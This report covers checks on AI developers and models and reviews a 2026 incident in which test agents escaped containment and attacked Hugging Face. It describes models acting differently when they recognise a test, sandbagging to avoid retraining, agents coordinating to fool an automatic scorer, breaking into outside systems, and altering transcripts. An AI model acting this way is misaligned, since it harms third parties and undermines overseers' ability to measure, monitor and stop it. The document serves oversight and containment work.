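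The researchers stress that a matching fingerprint supports a model's claimed identity but doesn't prove it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that a dishonest host could bypass ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful to customers.

Attestation is the strongest of these checks, but B would have to serve its public product from an enclave too. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on hardware from several makers so that each party can choose whose signature to trust. But the secrets are then exposed if any one of those systems fails.

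None of the identity checks can detect that a model was specially prepared for the tests. A model trained to behave well only during tests has the right hash, because it is the same model that is on sale.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose B sends a random 5% of customers' requests to a cheaper substitute, and the monitor can recognise every substituted answer. The chance that n random checks all miss the substitute is 0.95<sup>n</sup>. For 60 checks that is about 4.6%, so the monitor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one substituted answer. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the share of substituted answers.

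Deterring B may take far fewer. If undetected cheating gains B 10 and detection costs it 40, and q is the probability of detection, B's expected gain is

10(1 − q) − 40q = 10 − 50q

This falls below zero when q exceeds 20%, and five perfect checks give a q of about 23%. But if B's lawyers can halve B's loss from being caught to 20, the monitor needs a detection probability of more than a third to deter B.

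Recognition is never perfect, however. Suppose the monitor recognises only half of the substituted answers and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. With 60 checks, an honest developer then has a 45% chance of at least one flag, so a single flag can't count as proof. If the monitor raises the alarm only at three or more flags, it accuses an honest developer about 2% of the time, but it catches B only 34% of the time instead of 95%.

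That is still enough to deter B under the original assumptions. If the monitor punished every alarm, an honest developer would also lose 40 with probability f, the false-alarm rate. Cheating would then be worse than honesty only if q exceeded 0.2 + 0.8f, or about 22% here. The monitor could also repeat the 60 checks every quarter, which would give it about an 81% chance of catching B at least once a year. With three developers, it would raise a false alarm roughly every four years.

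Real detection rates vary much more than in this example. When a substitute answered 5% of 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected it between 0% and 96% of the time. The rate was above 20% in 12 of the 16 combinations. In the other four, the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The risk of detection could therefore deter B from using another company's cheap model but still leave it tempted to use its own old one.

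These calculations assume that B can't tell a check from a customer's request. If B recognises the monitor's accounts and always gives them the genuine model, 6,000 checks are no better than 60. The monitor could open ordinary customer accounts, and it could also ask large customers to share a random sample of their own exchanges, which B would have had no reason to treat differently.

### Models that recognise a test

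A model can recognise a test, much as Volkswagen's software did, even if nobody programmed it to. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the first as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

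This matters most for tests of behaviour. Suppose a model breaks its safety rules in 4% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and always follows the rules in those. The measured rate will be 0.8%, a fifth of the true rate.

There is some evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The size of the effect in ordinary use remains uncertain, because suppressing the signals may have disturbed the model in other ways.

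Models can also lower their scores on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of multiplication problems right when the documents it had read favoured a high score, but only 34% when they said that good arithmetic would lead to retraining that removed the skill. The researchers had given the model an unusually clear motive, so the experiment shows that models can sandbag but doesn't measure how often they do.

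Sandbagging is hard to detect from outside. In an exercise the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2025, one team trained five models, some of them to hide their abilities, and another team could not reliably tell which ones were doing so. Later analysis found that training the models on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the hidden performance. This training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a jump in score justifies further investigation but doesn't prove sandbagging.

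That check requires permission to train a copy of the model, which A, B and C may refuse for an ordinary ranking. They have little reason to worry about sandbagging on most of the 500 questions, since a low score would hurt their sales. The monitor should ask for permission mainly when a model seems surprisingly weak at something dangerous. Reading the model's reasoning is easier, but a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

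### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into another company. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability with 898 tasks. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities but had meant to keep the agents off the internet. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

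| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool warns of suspicious activity in the research network. Staff on call advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of an internal service, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
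| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI later established that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. According to a later update from OpenAI (2026), the agents had used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on other services. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July.

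METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted the benchmark's solutions.

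Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Within hours, some agents had worked out how to produce the answers the scorer required, but they held back because they believed the scorer would also check the record of how they got them. OpenAI had not included that check, so a simple false answer would have passed. The agents' mistaken belief kept them from submitting false answers but encouraged them to attempt a much more damaging form of cheating.

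Some systems also tried to falsify the records. METR found altered output in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. All the cases it found were small trials, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because METR found the alterations in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to check it.

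Outside experts mostly blamed the precautions, not the decision to run the test. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe of the start-up Abundant Security called such testing normal but said OpenAI should probably have cut the environment off from the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the agents were neither well contained nor well monitored. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the same internal model had already escaped from test environments without attacking another company, so OpenAI had had some warning.

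### The operator's duties

Whoever runs a test is responsible for keeping the model inside it. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared internal service that had one. For A, B and C, the monitor should block indirect routes to the internet as well as direct ones, and give each developer's model its own machines so that agents can't pass messages or read a rival's files. Before the test, it should pay someone to try to break out. It should also remove impossible tasks, since those seem to have caused much of the misconduct.

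The monitor needs to keep its logs outside any machine the model can control. Even then, it shouldn't rely on a single log. If an agent has altered the tool that reports a result, an outside log will record the false result. The monitor can catch this by comparing the transcript with separate records of network traffic and of the programs that ran.

Somebody on duty must have the authority to stop a run without asking the people who want its results. The staff who saw the alert on 27 June let the run continue, and OpenAI didn't begin to stop the tests for another 22 days. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is a good rule for the monitor to copy because it makes stopping the default. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though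 a system always looks better when its makers already know what to look for.

Anyone who may have been harmed should hear promptly, even if the operator is still unsure what happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but that was nine days after the break-in began. An early notice should give the times, network addresses and accounts involved so that the victim can search its own records. The monitor should also tell the developer whose model was responsible and preserve the evidence, whatever the contract says about who pays.

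The monitor should have its own means of analysing an attack. When Hugging Face analysed one, it first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. A monitor that tests models for hacking ability should install a similar model on its own computers before the first run.
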